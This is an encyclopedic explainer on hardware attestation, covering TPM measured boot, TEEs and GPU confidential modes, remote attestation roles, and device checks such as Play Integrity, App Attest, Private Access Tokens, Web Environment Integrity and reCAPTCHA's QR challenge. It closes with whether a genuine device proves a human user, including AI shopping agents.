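# Hardware Attestation in Web Access and AI Oversight

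## What hardware attestation is

Hardware attestation is a computer security technique in which a machine produces a signed report of what it is and which software it started with, so that someone elsewhere can decide whether to trust it. A chip inside the machine signs the report with a key that ordinary software on the machine cannot read. Companies use attestation to keep tampered laptops off their networks, and app makers use it to check that phones are unmodified, for instance with Google's Play Integrity service. Cloud customers use it to check a rented server before sending it confidential data. AI governance researchers have proposed using it to check how a developer trained a model, or which model a data centre is running.

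Hardware attestation addresses the old problem that software cannot reliably check itself. For example, malware that runs with the same privileges as an antivirus program can switch it off and stay hidden (Osborn and Challener, 2013, *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*). The record of what ran on a machine therefore has to be stored where ordinary software cannot rewrite it, which in practice means separate hardware.

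"Attestation" is also used more loosely. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, applies the word to assurances about an AI model's fairness and performance. Hardware attestation is narrower. Slides from the Trusted Computing Group (2024), an industry consortium, cite a definition from the US standards body NIST, in which hardware securely stores measurements, a digital signature covers them, and the requester checks both.

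### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). Any change to the file gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from a string to a file that produces it. In attestation, a measurement is a hash of software or settings that the hardware records as they load.

A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check that exactly that message was signed with the private key. A certificate is a signed statement about a public key, for example that the matching private key is inside a genuine chip of a certain model. Certificates form a chain when a chip maker's master key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, which signs the certificate of the individual chip. Someone who trusts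 the master key can then check a chip they have never seen.

### Secure boot and measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel loads drivers and everything else. Each stage controls what comes after it, so an attacker who replaces an early stage can subvert all the later ones.

Secure boot deals with this by refusing unapproved software. Microsoft's *Secure Boot* describes the version on its cloud servers. At the factory, the manufacturer stores a list of trusted signers and file hashes in the machine, and a list of revoked ones. At every stage, the firmware checks the next piece of software against both lists and does not load it if it fails. A hash that appears on both lists is treated as revoked.

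In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and passes the hash to the security hardware before starting it. Measured boot doesn't block anything, so a machine full of malware will boot as usual, but the malware's hash will be on the record. GRUB, a bootloader common on Linux machines, logs each command it executes and each file it loads, according to GRUB's *Measuring boot components*. Osborn and Challener consider measured boot much more comprehensive protection than secure boot. It does cover more, but it does nothing for security until someone reads the record, whereas secure boot works even on a laptop that never contacts anyone. Large operators combine the two. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* explains that the measurements from the company's cloud machines include whether secure boot was on and which signing keys it trusted.

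The record itself sits in special registers. Software cannot write a value into one of these registers directly and can only extend it, by this rule:

new value = hash(old value, next measurement)

The comma stands for joining the two strings end to end. In this example, a machine has three stages to measure, with measurements m1, m2 and m3, and a register that starts at a fixed value R0, normally all zeros. An asterisk marks the values that change when an attacker has altered the kernel.

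| Stage | Register after a clean start | Register with an altered kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | R1 = hash(R0, m1) | R1 = hash(R0, m1) |
| Kernel | R2 = hash(R1, m2) | R2* = hash(R1, m2*) |
| Drivers | R3 = hash(R2, m3) | R3* = hash(R2*, m3) |

The drivers and their measurement, m3, are identical in both columns, but the final value differs because R2* went into the last hash in place of R2. The altered kernel now runs the machine and can send further measurements of its choosing. To bring the register back to R3, it would need some x for which hash(R2*, x) equals R3, and a good hash function makes finding one infeasible. It also cannot remove the measurement of itself. Arthur and Challener stress in *Platform Configuration Registers* that extending is a one-way calculation, so an entry cannot be taken out. A restart clears the register, but the bootloader then measures the altered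 kernel again.

The final value doesn't show what the machine measured, so the machine also keeps an ordinary log of its measurements. Whoever checks the machine replays the log through the rule and checks whether the result matches the register. The log needs no special protection, because an altered log will not reproduce the register's value.

The sequence of measurements starts with code that nothing has measured. Osborn and Challener want that code write-protected, so that nobody can fake the sequence from the beginning. It belongs to the root of trust, the key and hardware that every later check assumes to be trustworthy. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) defines a root of trust as a component whose misbehaviour nobody can detect, so somebody, normally the manufacturer, has to vouch for it.

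### The TPM and the trusted execution environment

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip, or firmware doing the same job, that stores keys and measurements and can sign them. It contains the registers described above. The Trusted Computing Group, which writes the TPM specification, wanted a part that added no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so the chip was designed only to respond to commands. It does not monitor the computer, so another trusted component has to send it the measurements, as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module — Part 1* also explains. The measured software runs on the ordinary processor in ordinary memory, where an administrator can usually read it.

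A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that runs programs and that the rest of the machine, including its operator, should be unable to read or alter. RAND describes the usual mechanism as an engine that encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. A TPM supplies evidence about the whole machine from the firmware up, whereas a TEE isolates programs and supplies evidence about the protected area, which can remove the need to trust the host's operating system. The two can overlap. Trusted Firmware-A's *Interaction between Measured Boot and an fTPM (PoC)* documents a TPM that is itself a program inside the protected "secure world" of an Arm processor.

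Phones have the smallest kind of trusted execution environment (TEE). Apple's is the Secure Enclave, and Android phones use the secure world of their Arm processors or a separate chip. These TEEs store keys and check fingerprints, and most apps never run inside them.

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, and a cloud provider runs many of them on one server. Cloud providers also offer confidential virtual machines, which run inside a TEE with their memory encrypted so that the host can't read it. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

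The newest kind is the confidential mode of AI chips. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), it arose because early work protected only the central processor, and large language models then moved much of the computation onto graphics processors (GPUs), outside the protected area. NVIDIA added a confidential mode with its Hopper generation of chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025) explains that each chip has a key fused into it and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and that data travels encrypted between the GPU and a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. When eight Hopper chips serve one virtual machine, the traffic among the chips is unencrypted, but the later Blackwell generation encrypts it. NVIDIA designed the mode to withstand software attacks and basic physical ones, such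 as a probe on the wiring between chips, and explicitly leaves sophisticated physical attacks out of scope.

### One remote attestation, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to run an AI model over patient records on a rented GPU server. The records are encrypted, and the hospital will release the decryption key only to a machine that passes hardware attestation.

1. The hospital's side sends a fresh challenge, a random number known as a nonce. Without it, the operator could save a good report, change the software, and present the old report again.
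2. The server collects its measurements. Most of them date from startup and are already in the hardware.
3. The chip signs the measurements together with the nonce, using a key whose private half never leaves it. On a TPM the result is a "quote", and the signing key serves no other purpose.
4. The checker follows the certificate chain from the signing key up to the chip maker and confirms that the maker has not revoked any certificate on the way.
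5. The checker compares the measurements with expected values, usually ones that the makers of the hardware and software have published.
6. The hospital decides. If everything matches its policy, it sends the key.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the standard vocabulary of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) for the parties in this exchange. The attester is the machine that produces the report, the verifier is the service that judges it, and the relying party acts on the judgement. An endorser vouches for the hardware, typically by issuing its certificate, and a reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. Two models are common. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result, and can show that result to any number of relying parties. In the background-check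 model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to a verifier.

The hospital could in principle be its own verifier, but few relying parties are. In a 2026 draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues describe the evidence as complex and think it unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise it. On a GPU server, the work is divided further. Intel documents a combined check in which its own service verifies the report from the Intel processor, forwards the GPU's evidence to an NVIDIA service, and includes NVIDIA's signed result in its own. For the GPU, NVIDIA built the chip, certified its key, published the expected values and ran the verifier. The RATS architecture allows one company to fill several roles, and a hospital that uses this check relies on NVIDIA at every step concerning the GPU.

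The last step must have consequences. The Trusted Computing Group warns in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a verifier that only logs results where nobody looks has no effect on security. When a server in Microsoft's cloud fails attestation, the service blocks all communication with it until staff have investigated. However, a faulty signal can cause a strict system to reject working AI hardware worth millions.

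The Trusted Computing Group calls a variant with no report implicit attestation. The hardware makes a secret available only when the machine is in the right state, so using the secret successfully proves that state. For example, Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption ties its key to the TPM's registers, so a disk stays locked if malware has changed the bootloader.

### What a valid report supports

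A valid report supports only the claim that a key certified by the chip maker signed these measurements after the challenge was sent. The checker then infers that the machine started with software matching those measurements. This inference holds only if the key has stayed inside the chip and the root of trust measured the software accurately, and the checker relies on the manufacturer's assurance for both.

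An attestation statement describes a system's state at launch. NVIDIA describes the attestation handshake as typically a one-time event at startup, after which the work runs without further checks. A nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the measurements it covers may be weeks old. If someone updates the software in the meantime, the evidence is out of date until the hardware measures again. If an attacker exploits a bug in a running program, the hash of the file it started from stays the same.

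A match also doesn't show that the software is good, since a flawed program has a valid hash too. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit or published code. The hard case it considers is a state that compels a cloud provider to install a compromised build, where an opaque hash doesn't help the customer. A public log of every released build would help somewhat, because the operator could no longer install a malicious build and hide it afterwards, though nobody is obliged to inspect the entries.

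The report establishes device genuineness, the claim that the device is an approved model running approved software. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that should admit only the laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. The report also does not identify the user. A genuine phone may be in the hands of its owner, a thief, or an operator running a script on a rack of identical phones.

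Each attestation report covers only one machine. A site with a thousand AI chips could submit valid reports from a hundred of them, and nothing in those reports would reveal the other nine hundred.

How far the remaining assurance can be trusted depends on who holds the hardware. When a company checks its own laptops, the company and the employee are mostly on the same side and the adversary is malware. In many other uses, the person being checked has the device. Birkholz and colleagues write that a device's own user or owner must often be unable to extract its keys, since otherwise they could forge reports, and give the mobile phone as one example. They also describe a manufacturer that wants to hide a machine-learning model from the customers who bought the device it runs on. Confidential computing similarly has to guard against the cloud operator, and any scheme in which an AI developer's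 own data centre reports to a regulator would have to guard against the developer. Someone who owns the machine can open the case and work on it for as long as they like, so Birkholz and colleagues observe that a checker may reasonably trust a device on its own premises and distrust the same device on someone else's.

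## How websites and apps check that a device is genuine

A bank communicates with its customers' phones only over the internet, so a message that seems to come from its app may come from a modified copy of the app or from a program on a rented server that imitates many phones. Google and Apple, which make the operating systems on nearly all phones, both offer developers ways to use attestation to tell these cases apart. Their schemes differ in who checks the hardware's report and how much the checker can learn about the device's user.

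### Play Integrity

Play Integrity is Google's service for Android apps. When a user does something worth protecting, such as transferring money, the app requests a token from the Google Play software on the phone. The request includes a hash of the action's details, or a nonce from the developer's server, so that a token for one action doesn't work for another. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains that on those versions, the phone's protected hardware also reports how the phone started, using a key that Google provisioned. Google's servers evaluate the evidence and return an encrypted token, which the app sends to the developer's server. That server normally sends the token to Google for decryption and then reads the result.

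Google is therefore the verifier and the developer is the relying party. The developer receives Google's conclusion rather than the hardware's report. By default, that conclusion covers whether Google Play recognises the app's code, whether the user got the app from Google Play, and whether the device is genuine. If someone installs the same app from another source, Google reports them as "unlicensed", regardless of how secure their phone is.

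The device part of the answer has grades. Google's *Setup* guide defines them as follows for Android 13 and later.

| Label | What Google requires |
|---|---|
| Basic integrity | A hardware report that traces back to a Google root key. The bootloader may be unlocked, and Google may never have certified the device. |
| Device integrity | Hardware proof that the bootloader is locked and that the phone loaded a certified manufacturer's version of Android. |
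| Strong integrity | Device integrity, plus security updates within the last year for every part of the system. |
| No label | Signs of attack, or of an owner who has taken full control of the system ("rooting"), or an emulator that fails Google's checks. |

To earn certification, a device must pass hundreds of Google's compatibility tests and ship with Google Play Protect anti-malware software. A phone with only the basic label is probably a physical Android phone, but Google won't vouch for its security and can't rule out that it is relaying requests for an imitation phone elsewhere.

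The labels work differently on Android 12 and earlier, where strong integrity requires hardware proof of how the phone started but no recent update. A phone running one of those versions can therefore earn the top label years after its last patch, while a phone on a newer version that is fourteen months behind on updates cannot. Google advises developers to check the Android version alongside the label.

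Elliott (2024), in *Making the Play Integrity API faster, more resilient, and more private*, announced the stricter definitions, which Google applied to all apps in May 2025. Hardware evidence makes verdicts harder and more expensive to fake, and Google expected to collect about 90% fewer signals from each device for the default verdict. It estimated that strong verdicts would fall by about 14.5%, and device integrity verdicts by only 0.4%. Elliott also reports that apps using Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to Play Integrity, because developers who chose the service may well take other precautions too.

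Developers who distribute through Google Play can request additional signals. One reports whether other apps on the phone could be recording the screen or controlling it. Another gives a level for the number of tokens the phone has requested for that app in the past hour. The top level starts above 50 for ordinary requests, and a high count may mean that one genuine phone is supplying verdicts to many bots. With "device recall", a developer can set three yes-or-no flags for a particular phone, for example to record that someone has already used a free trial on it. Google stores the flags on its own servers, and according to its *Overview of the Play Integrity API* they remain after the app is reinstalled or the phone is factory reset.

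Google's *Terms of Service and data safety* lists what the service always collects: the app's name, version and signing certificate, whether the accounts signed in on the phone have a licence for the app, and the phone's attestation certificate. Google forbids developers from using the service to track people or devices. It says that it shares the data with no third party and deletes it after a fixed period, whose length it doesn't give. Despite these policies, the design would let Google link each check to a particular phone, because the phone's certificate and the app's name arrive together.

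Google points out that Play Integrity doesn't block anybody and that developers decide how to respond. It recommends responses such as an extra verification step for a less trusted phone, rather than refusal. But developers base that decision on labels that Google defined, and a developer who insists on device integrity has adopted Google's certification programme as the test. They could instead check the hardware's report themselves. GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused variant of Android, notes that apps using hardware attestation directly can accept other operating systems and still check how recent their patches are. GrapheneOS has an interest here, but Google agrees that any Android developer can check such a report against Google's public root certificate, and presents Play Integrity as a way to avoid the complexity. The hardware can attest to an operating system that Google hasn't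 certified, but Google's policy, one layer up in the trust stack, denies that system the device label.

### App Attest

With Apple's App Attest, the developer's own server does the checking. *Validating apps that connect to your server* describes the procedure, which has a long first stage and a short second stage that is repeated.

1. The app creates a pair of keys on the device. The Secure Enclave guards the private key.
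2. The app fetches a one-time challenge from the developer's server and asks Apple's service to attest the new key.
3. Apple's service returns a certificate for the public key. The certificate contains a hash that mixes in the challenge and the app's identity.
4. The developer's server follows the certificate chain up to Apple's root certificate, recomputes the hash, checks that the app named is its own, and stores the public key with the user's account.

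From then on, the app signs important requests with the same private key, without involving Apple. Each signature covers the request, a fresh challenge and a counter that must be higher than last time, so an eavesdropper can't reuse an old signed request.

Through App Attest, a developer learns that a real Apple device holds the key and that the app is the developer's own. The developer also learns the app's version and how it reached the device, such as through the App Store or a company's internal distribution. App Attest doesn't grade devices with a series of labels, as Google's system does. Mac owners can loosen their device's protections more freely than iPhone owners can, so on a Mac the server also checks a value that shows whether System Integrity Protection and the full security mode are on. Apple tells developers to accept only the exact value that shows both are on. In a 2026 session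 for developers, Apple listed macOS 27 among the systems that App Attest supports.

The stored key identifies one installation of one app. That adds little to what a developer knows about a logged-in customer, and because each app makes its own keys, two developers can't match their customers by comparing keys. Apple can more easily match them because it sees which device asks it to attest a key and for which app. For fraud checks, the developer's server can send Apple a receipt from the first stage, and Apple says it returns an approximate count of the keys the app has attested on that device in about the past 30 days. A high count may mean that one compromised device is signing for many altered copies of the app, though Apple cautions that the count indicates only a likelihood. Apple must group keys by device to produce the count, so it can link them. It sees less than Google does, because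 it observes the first registration and not every later use.

### Private Access Tokens

Checking a device is harder for a website than for an app, because the website's developer has no code of its own on the phone and many visitors never log in. Sites have therefore relied on CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as picking out traffic lights. In 2022 Apple introduced an alternative called Private Access Tokens, described in its developer talk *Replace CAPTCHAs with Private Access Tokens*. An iPhone or Mac can use a token to show a website that Apple has approved the device, without identifying the device to the website or the website to Apple.

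The tokens use Privacy Pass, a protocol that the IETF standardised in three documents in 2024. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, RFC 9576) divides the work among four roles. Apple's version assigns these roles as follows.

| Role | Who plays it | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | The iPhone or Mac | Everything in the exchange | Nothing |
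| Attester | Apple | The device and its Apple account | Which website wants the token |
| Issuer | A company such as Cloudflare or Fastly | That Apple approved some device | Which device, and the finished token |
| Website | Any site that trusts the issuer | That some approved device answered its challenge | Which device, and whose |

In Privacy Pass, unlike in the RATS architecture, the attester is the party that checks the machine and not the machine itself.

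The website answers a page request with a challenge that names an issuer it trusts. *The Privacy Pass HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Pauly, Valdez and Wood, RFC 9577) specifies the format. The phone composes a message from a random number, a hash of the challenge and the identity of the issuer's key, then scrambles, or "blinds", the message and sends it to Apple. Apple checks the device using certificates in the phone's Secure Enclave and confirms that the account is in good standing. It can refuse a device that asks for suspiciously many tokens. If Apple is satisfied, it forwards the blinded message to the issuer, which trusts Apple's judgement and signs it. The phone removes the blinding and gives the website the message and the signature, which the website checks with the issuer's public key.

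*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols* (RFC 9578), by Celi, Davidson and colleagues, defines two ways of issuing tokens. In one, only the issuer can check a finished token. In the other, which Apple's tokens use, anyone with the public key can check it. This second method uses a blind signature, which the signer puts on a message it cannot see and so cannot later recognise.

### A blind signature in small numbers

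The blind signature behind these tokens uses RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems. RSA does its arithmetic "mod N", which means keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number N. In a small example with N = 33, the issuer publishes N and an exponent e = 3, and keeps a second exponent d = 7 secret. The exponents undo each other, so raising any whole number from 0 to 32 to the power 3, and the result to the power 7, gives the original number mod 33. To sign a message, the issuer raises it to the power 7 mod 33. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3 mod 33 and comparing the result with the message.

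Suppose the phone wants a signature on the message 5 and doesn't want the issuer to see it.

1. The phone picks a random blinding factor, here 2. It raises the factor to the public power 3, which gives 8, and multiplies the message by that: 5 × 8 = 40, and 40 mod 33 = 7. The phone sends 7.
2. The issuer signs what it received: 7⁷ mod 33 = 28. It returns 28.
3. The phone divides by its blinding factor: 28 ÷ 2 = 14. That is the signature on 5.
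4. The website receives 5 and 14 and checks them: 14³ = 2744, which is 83 × 33 + 5, so the remainder is 5. The signature is valid.

The unblinding works because the issuer's secret exponent acted on both parts of the number it received. The 8 was 2 to the power 3, and raising that to the power 7 turns it back into 2. The issuer therefore returned the signature on 5 multiplied by 2. The phone divided this by 2 and got 14, the same signature the issuer would have produced by signing 5 openly.

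The issuer handled 7 and 28, and the website holds 5 and 14. If the two companies compared records, they could not tell that these numbers belong together, because the message 10 with a blinding factor of 16 would also have produced 7. Some blinding factor would connect any token the website holds to any request in the issuer's log, so every request fits equally well, however much computing power the companies have.

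With N = 33 the system offers no protection against forgery, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret exponent. Real issuers use an N of more than 600 decimal digits, and the phone hashes and pads the message before blinding it.

Blinding hides the device's identity mathematically, but others may still be able to infer it. If Apple sees a device ask for a token and a small website receives one a moment later, the two could compare times and guess that the same device was involved. An issuer could also cheat by using a different key for each visitor, which would make the visitor identifiable. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood discuss both problems, and for the second, clients need a way to check that everyone gets the same key.

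Apple still sees the device in a Private Access Token request, but not the name of the website, so it has no record linking the two that it could misuse. A Play Integrity request gives Google both the phone's certificate and the app's name, and only a promise about data handling keeps Google from linking them in its records.

Blinding protects privacy but does not change which devices are eligible for tokens. Apple decides which devices qualify, and a device with no attester gets no token. Apple advised sites to treat the tokens as optional and not to delay loading a page for one, but the protocol does not require them to follow that advice.

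### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023 a group of Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity (WEI), which would make attestation available to the whole web through the browser. Wiser (2023) presented the proposal to the developers of Chromium, the open-source code underneath Chrome, in *Intent to Prototype* on 8 May.

A web page would call a new browser function, and the browser would pass the request to an attester, normally part of the operating system. The attester would sign a token stating that it trusted the environment the page was running in. The page would send the token to the website's server, which could check the signature itself. The first version would cover only Android. In the design document, the engineers ruled out putting a unique device identifier in the token but considered naming the browser. They had not yet published how the tokens would be issued, which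 would determine how much the attester could learn about people's browsing. Wiser expected the issuing process to provoke more public discussion.

The stated purpose was partly to protect privacy. Many websites try to check that a visitor is a real person with a real device by fingerprinting, which means collecting details such as screen size and installed fonts until the combination is nearly unique. Fingerprinting also lets them track people who have refused cookies. Wiser wanted sites to replace it with a signal that would reveal less and be harder for fraudsters to fake. He said users would see fewer fake accounts spreading spam and have a better chance of buying concert tickets before bots did.

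The first critic to reply on the mailing list had a rooted phone and expected websites to lock it out. Wiser answered that he had the same worry, and that the design explicitly aimed to let browsers use the web without attestation. To support that goal, he suggested a holdback, in which a browser capable of attestation would behave as though it had none for a certain share of visits. If the share were 5%, a shop that turned away everyone without a token would also lose 5% of the customers it meant to admit, and would presumably stop requiring one.

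If a holdback forces sites to treat a missing token as normal, bots will simply not send one. Wiser acknowledged that anti-fraud companies had already told him a holdback would make the feature less valuable to them. Without a holdback, though, sites could demand a token from everybody. Rick Byers, who works on Chrome, thought the problem would be easier to solve if attestation was only ever one probabilistic signal among several, with a holdback that started large and shrank if no harm appeared. He also asked what would happen to somebody who built their own browser from source, since new browsers have always succeeded by imitating established ones. Wiser had no firm answer, but said he would not be surprised if holdbacks turned out to be the solution. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, called for the proposal to be retracted. He thought a holdback would cancel WEI's small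 benefit against fraud and still fail to stop sites from locking out particular browsers.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, doubted that a holdback would protect anyone. It argued that some sites would accept losing a small percentage of visitors, or tell them to reset their browser until they got a token. It also saw a conflict of interest in Google setting the percentage, since Google sells advertising and would earn more from clicks that it could authenticate. EFF's main objection was that users would lose the ability to send a site false information about their browser, which privacy tools now do so that sites can't discriminate against people who protect themselves. Under WEI a user could decline to send a token but could not edit one.

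EFF granted that there was arguably some truth in each of WEI's promised benefits, but compared the scheme to handcuffing every shopper to prevent shoplifting. It did not want attestation banned, and thought that makers of voting machines might reasonably use it to check their equipment and that human rights workers might use it to find out whether someone had hacked their phones.

Makers of rival browsers objected to WEI's effect on competition. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, formally opposed the proposal, arguing that any browser that follows the common standards should automatically be part of the web. It added that tools for detecting "non-human" traffic would obstruct assistive technology, automated testing, archives and search engines. Brave, whose browser is built on Chromium, announced that it would leave WEI out, arguing that the feature would move power from users to large websites,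 many of them Google's. Julien Picalausa (2023) of Vivaldi, another Chromium-based browser company, asked in *Unpacking Google's new "dangerous" Web-Environment-Integrity specification* who would decide which browsers to trust. A new browser would start out untrusted and would have to persuade the attesters to trust it, and on Android the attester would be Google.

Leaving the feature out would not have protected a browser, because websites would have required it. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* illustrates the stakes with Chrome's own launch. Chrome worked with every existing web server because servers accepted requests from any browser. By contrast, US telephone customers could connect only devices supplied by the telephone company until regulators ruled otherwise in 1968, and answering machines and modems became practical only after that.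 Much of what people now do in browsers, such as blocking ads, translating pages or having them read aloud, also depends on users controlling the browser.

On 2 November 2023, Google announced in *Increasing trust for embedded media*, a post on its Android developers' blog, that the Chrome team was no longer considering the WEI proposal. In the same post, Google introduced a narrower replacement, a media integrity check for web pages displayed inside Android apps. The replacement still uses attestation, but only within apps rather than across the open web.

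### reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification

Google's next attempt to bring device attestation to websites was part of a product called Google Cloud Fraud Defense. It expands reCAPTCHA, Google's service for telling people from bots and the source of many of the web's picture puzzles. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) presented the product on 22 April 2026 and said it would also handle AI agents, which now shop and fill in forms on people's behalf. Existing reCAPTCHA customers became Fraud Defense customers automatically. One of the product's features is a challenge in which the visitor scans a QR code with a phone.

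A visitor on a laptop sees a QR code instead of a picture puzzle and scans it with their phone. On Android they then press one button to confirm and another to finish, while on an iPhone they press only the finish button. The phone does the check in its trusted execution environment, according to Google Cloud. Someone browsing on a phone gets a button instead of a code. The website receives a response token, as it does with the older puzzles, and asks Google to assess it.

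Google's reason for moving the check to a second device is that automated tools and click farms, where people solve puzzles for pay, can now get past visual and audio challenges. An attacker with a good image model can solve a picture puzzle for almost nothing, but must obtain phones to pass a challenge that requires an approved one. Zhen says the aim is to make automated fraud uneconomic and to prove that a human is present. The economic argument is much stronger, because confirming that a phone is genuine does not establish who scanned the code.

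To pass, an Android phone needs version 25.41.30 or later of Google Play services, the background software Google supplies with certified Android phones. For iPhones, Google Cloud requires iOS 16 or later, but the Google support page accepts iOS 15 for scanning and sends owners of the oldest supported versions to a separate app. Heise's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* pointed out that Android variants without Google's software normally lack Play services, so their users could have trouble. The Play services requirement predates the announcement. PiunikaWeb (2026) found an October 2025 copy of the support page in the Internet Archive that already required a slightly earlier version.

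Google calls the feature experimental. According to the support page, visitors who can't complete it can click through to a visual or audio challenge. An earlier version of the page didn't mention this option. In July 2026, Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* listed the QR code as available in Preview, along with a tool for writing rules about when a visitor gets a challenge.

Google decides whether the device passes this challenge. Its widget displays the QR code on the website and its software confirms the scan on an Android phone, so it could link the phone to the website visit. Google's instructions for the challenge describe no blinding step that would prevent this, and they don't name the attestation service that the phone uses. A separate reCAPTCHA product for Android apps automatically includes signals from Play Integrity, but Google hasn't stated whether the QR code challenge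 also uses them.

### Is it WEI again?

Writing for EFF, Doctorow (2026) argues in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* that the scheme's QR code will let companies block people who run versions of Android without Google's software, many of whom choose them for privacy. He says attestation lets a server refuse to deal with someone until they turn off their ad blocker. He describes the new scheme as a technical extension of the commercial restrictions Google has long placed on rival versions of Android.

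The comparison holds for the Android users he has in mind. In both schemes, protected hardware produces a description of the device that the owner can't edit, and a website acts on it. On Android, Google's software determines which devices pass. A well-maintained phone with no Google software fails for a reason unrelated to its security. The owner of the rooted phone made the same complaint about WEI in 2023.

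Doctorow's point about ad blockers applies poorly to the QR code. WEI would have attested the environment that displayed the page, whereas the QR code attests a phone, and the page may be open on a different machine. A person running Firefox on Linux with ad blockers on can pass by scanning the code with an ordinary iPhone. Google's published instructions describe no check of the browser or its extensions. The QR code is also less of a threat to new browsers, because a browser maker doesn't need anyone's approval for its users to scan it.

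WEI was also meant to be a feature of the web platform that any page could call silently on any visit. The QR code interrupts people, which gives a shop a reason to use it sparingly, and Android Authority reported that it appears when the system flags something as suspicious. But websites partly control how often it appears, because Google's rule-writing tool lets them trigger challenges based on a risk score, an internet address or the browser's description of itself. A site could write a rule to challenge everyone who uses a particular browser.

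Because Google built this as a commercial product and not as a web standard, other browser makers don't have to adopt it and websites can buy a rival service. That makes it less dangerous in one respect, but it is also harder to oppose. WEI had to go through public mailing lists and a standards process, where Mozilla, Brave and others objected to a draft before any website depended on it. Google can release a product without their consent. According to PiunikaWeb, the Play services requirement was on Google's support page for months before anyone reported on it. Google says that its fraud platform protects more than 14 million domains, and it can offer the new challenge to all of them as an update.

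"Every bit as bad" is too strong for the scheme as it stood in 2026, mainly because a person without an approved phone can still choose a picture or audio puzzle. That option does what the holdback was supposed to do in WEI, and does it better because it is open to everyone rather than a random few. Like the holdback, it is also open to bots, which can choose the puzzle as easily as a person can, and Google introduced the QR code because bots can solve the puzzles. If Google closes that gap by removing the puzzles, sites that use the challenge will be able to demand an attested phone from any visitor. The WEI proposal had at least stated the aim of avoiding that outcome.

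## Whether a genuine device shows a human user

Website operators who require an attested phone usually want to know whether a visitor is a person, and often whether that person has already signed up under another name. Using attestation to answer these questions relies on a chain of four claims: the device is genuine, so its software is unmodified, so a person is operating it, so each device represents one person.

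| Claim | What attestation contributes | What the site has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The device is genuine | A signature that traces back to the maker's root key | The key has never left the chip |
| Its software is unmodified | Evidence of what loaded at startup and, in some schemes, which app is asking | Nobody has exploited a bug since then |
| A person is operating it | Nothing | Approved software acts only when a person touches the screen |
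| Each device stands for one person | Nothing | Nobody controls many devices, and nobody shares one |

Attestation supports the claims about hardware and software fairly well. It does not support the claims about people, because an approved phone running approved software produces the same report whoever or whatever is pressing the buttons. A phone could provide somewhat better evidence of a human user, since its protected hardware also checks fingerprints and could sign a statement that an enrolled finger had touched the sensor. Google's QR code challenge requires only button presses. Even a fingerprint would not show how many other phones the same person owns.

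### Five visitors

OpenAI's Dots are AI agents that act for a subscriber without waiting for instructions. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a price cut on a television its owner bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Dots keep working after the owner closes the app, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that they can now sign in to websites through a password manager.

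Suppose the shop's website responds to the Dot with a QR code, and the owner scans it. The phone is genuine and a person took part, but a program is still browsing the shop's pages. The check has worked if the shop wanted a responsible person behind the request, but it has failed if the shop wanted only human visitors. Zhen presents the QR code as serving the first aim, by bringing a human into the loop when an agent's behaviour looks fraudulent. An agent that ran on the phone itself and could control the screen would be a harder problem, because it might press the buttons too.

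In September 2026 Amazon began telling users of Meta's Muse, a similar agent launched in the same month as Dots, that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated its conditions of use. According to The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026), Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and seemed to capture customers' credentials, while Meta said the agent could not see login or card details. Banks and airlines have turned agents away too. In *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, Neely (2026) reports Meta's answer that a site which blocks a personal agent also blocks the customer behind it. Evidence about a device cannot settle the two companies' disagreement over whether a customer's permission to use a shop extends to the customer's software.

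Some of the blocking is accidental. Human-verification prompts have stopped agents even on partner sites such as Walmart's, according to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

An operator with a hundred genuine phones can pass attestation on all of them and appear to a website as a hundred customers. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues argue in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that phone numbers, email addresses and even purpose-built hardware authenticators are not scarce enough to show that one user is distinct from another. A phone costs more than an email address, but one person can still buy several. They also expect "authentication farms", where people pass a check and then hand the account to an AI, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs. On such a farm, a person operates each phone during the check, but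 all the accounts belong to one party.

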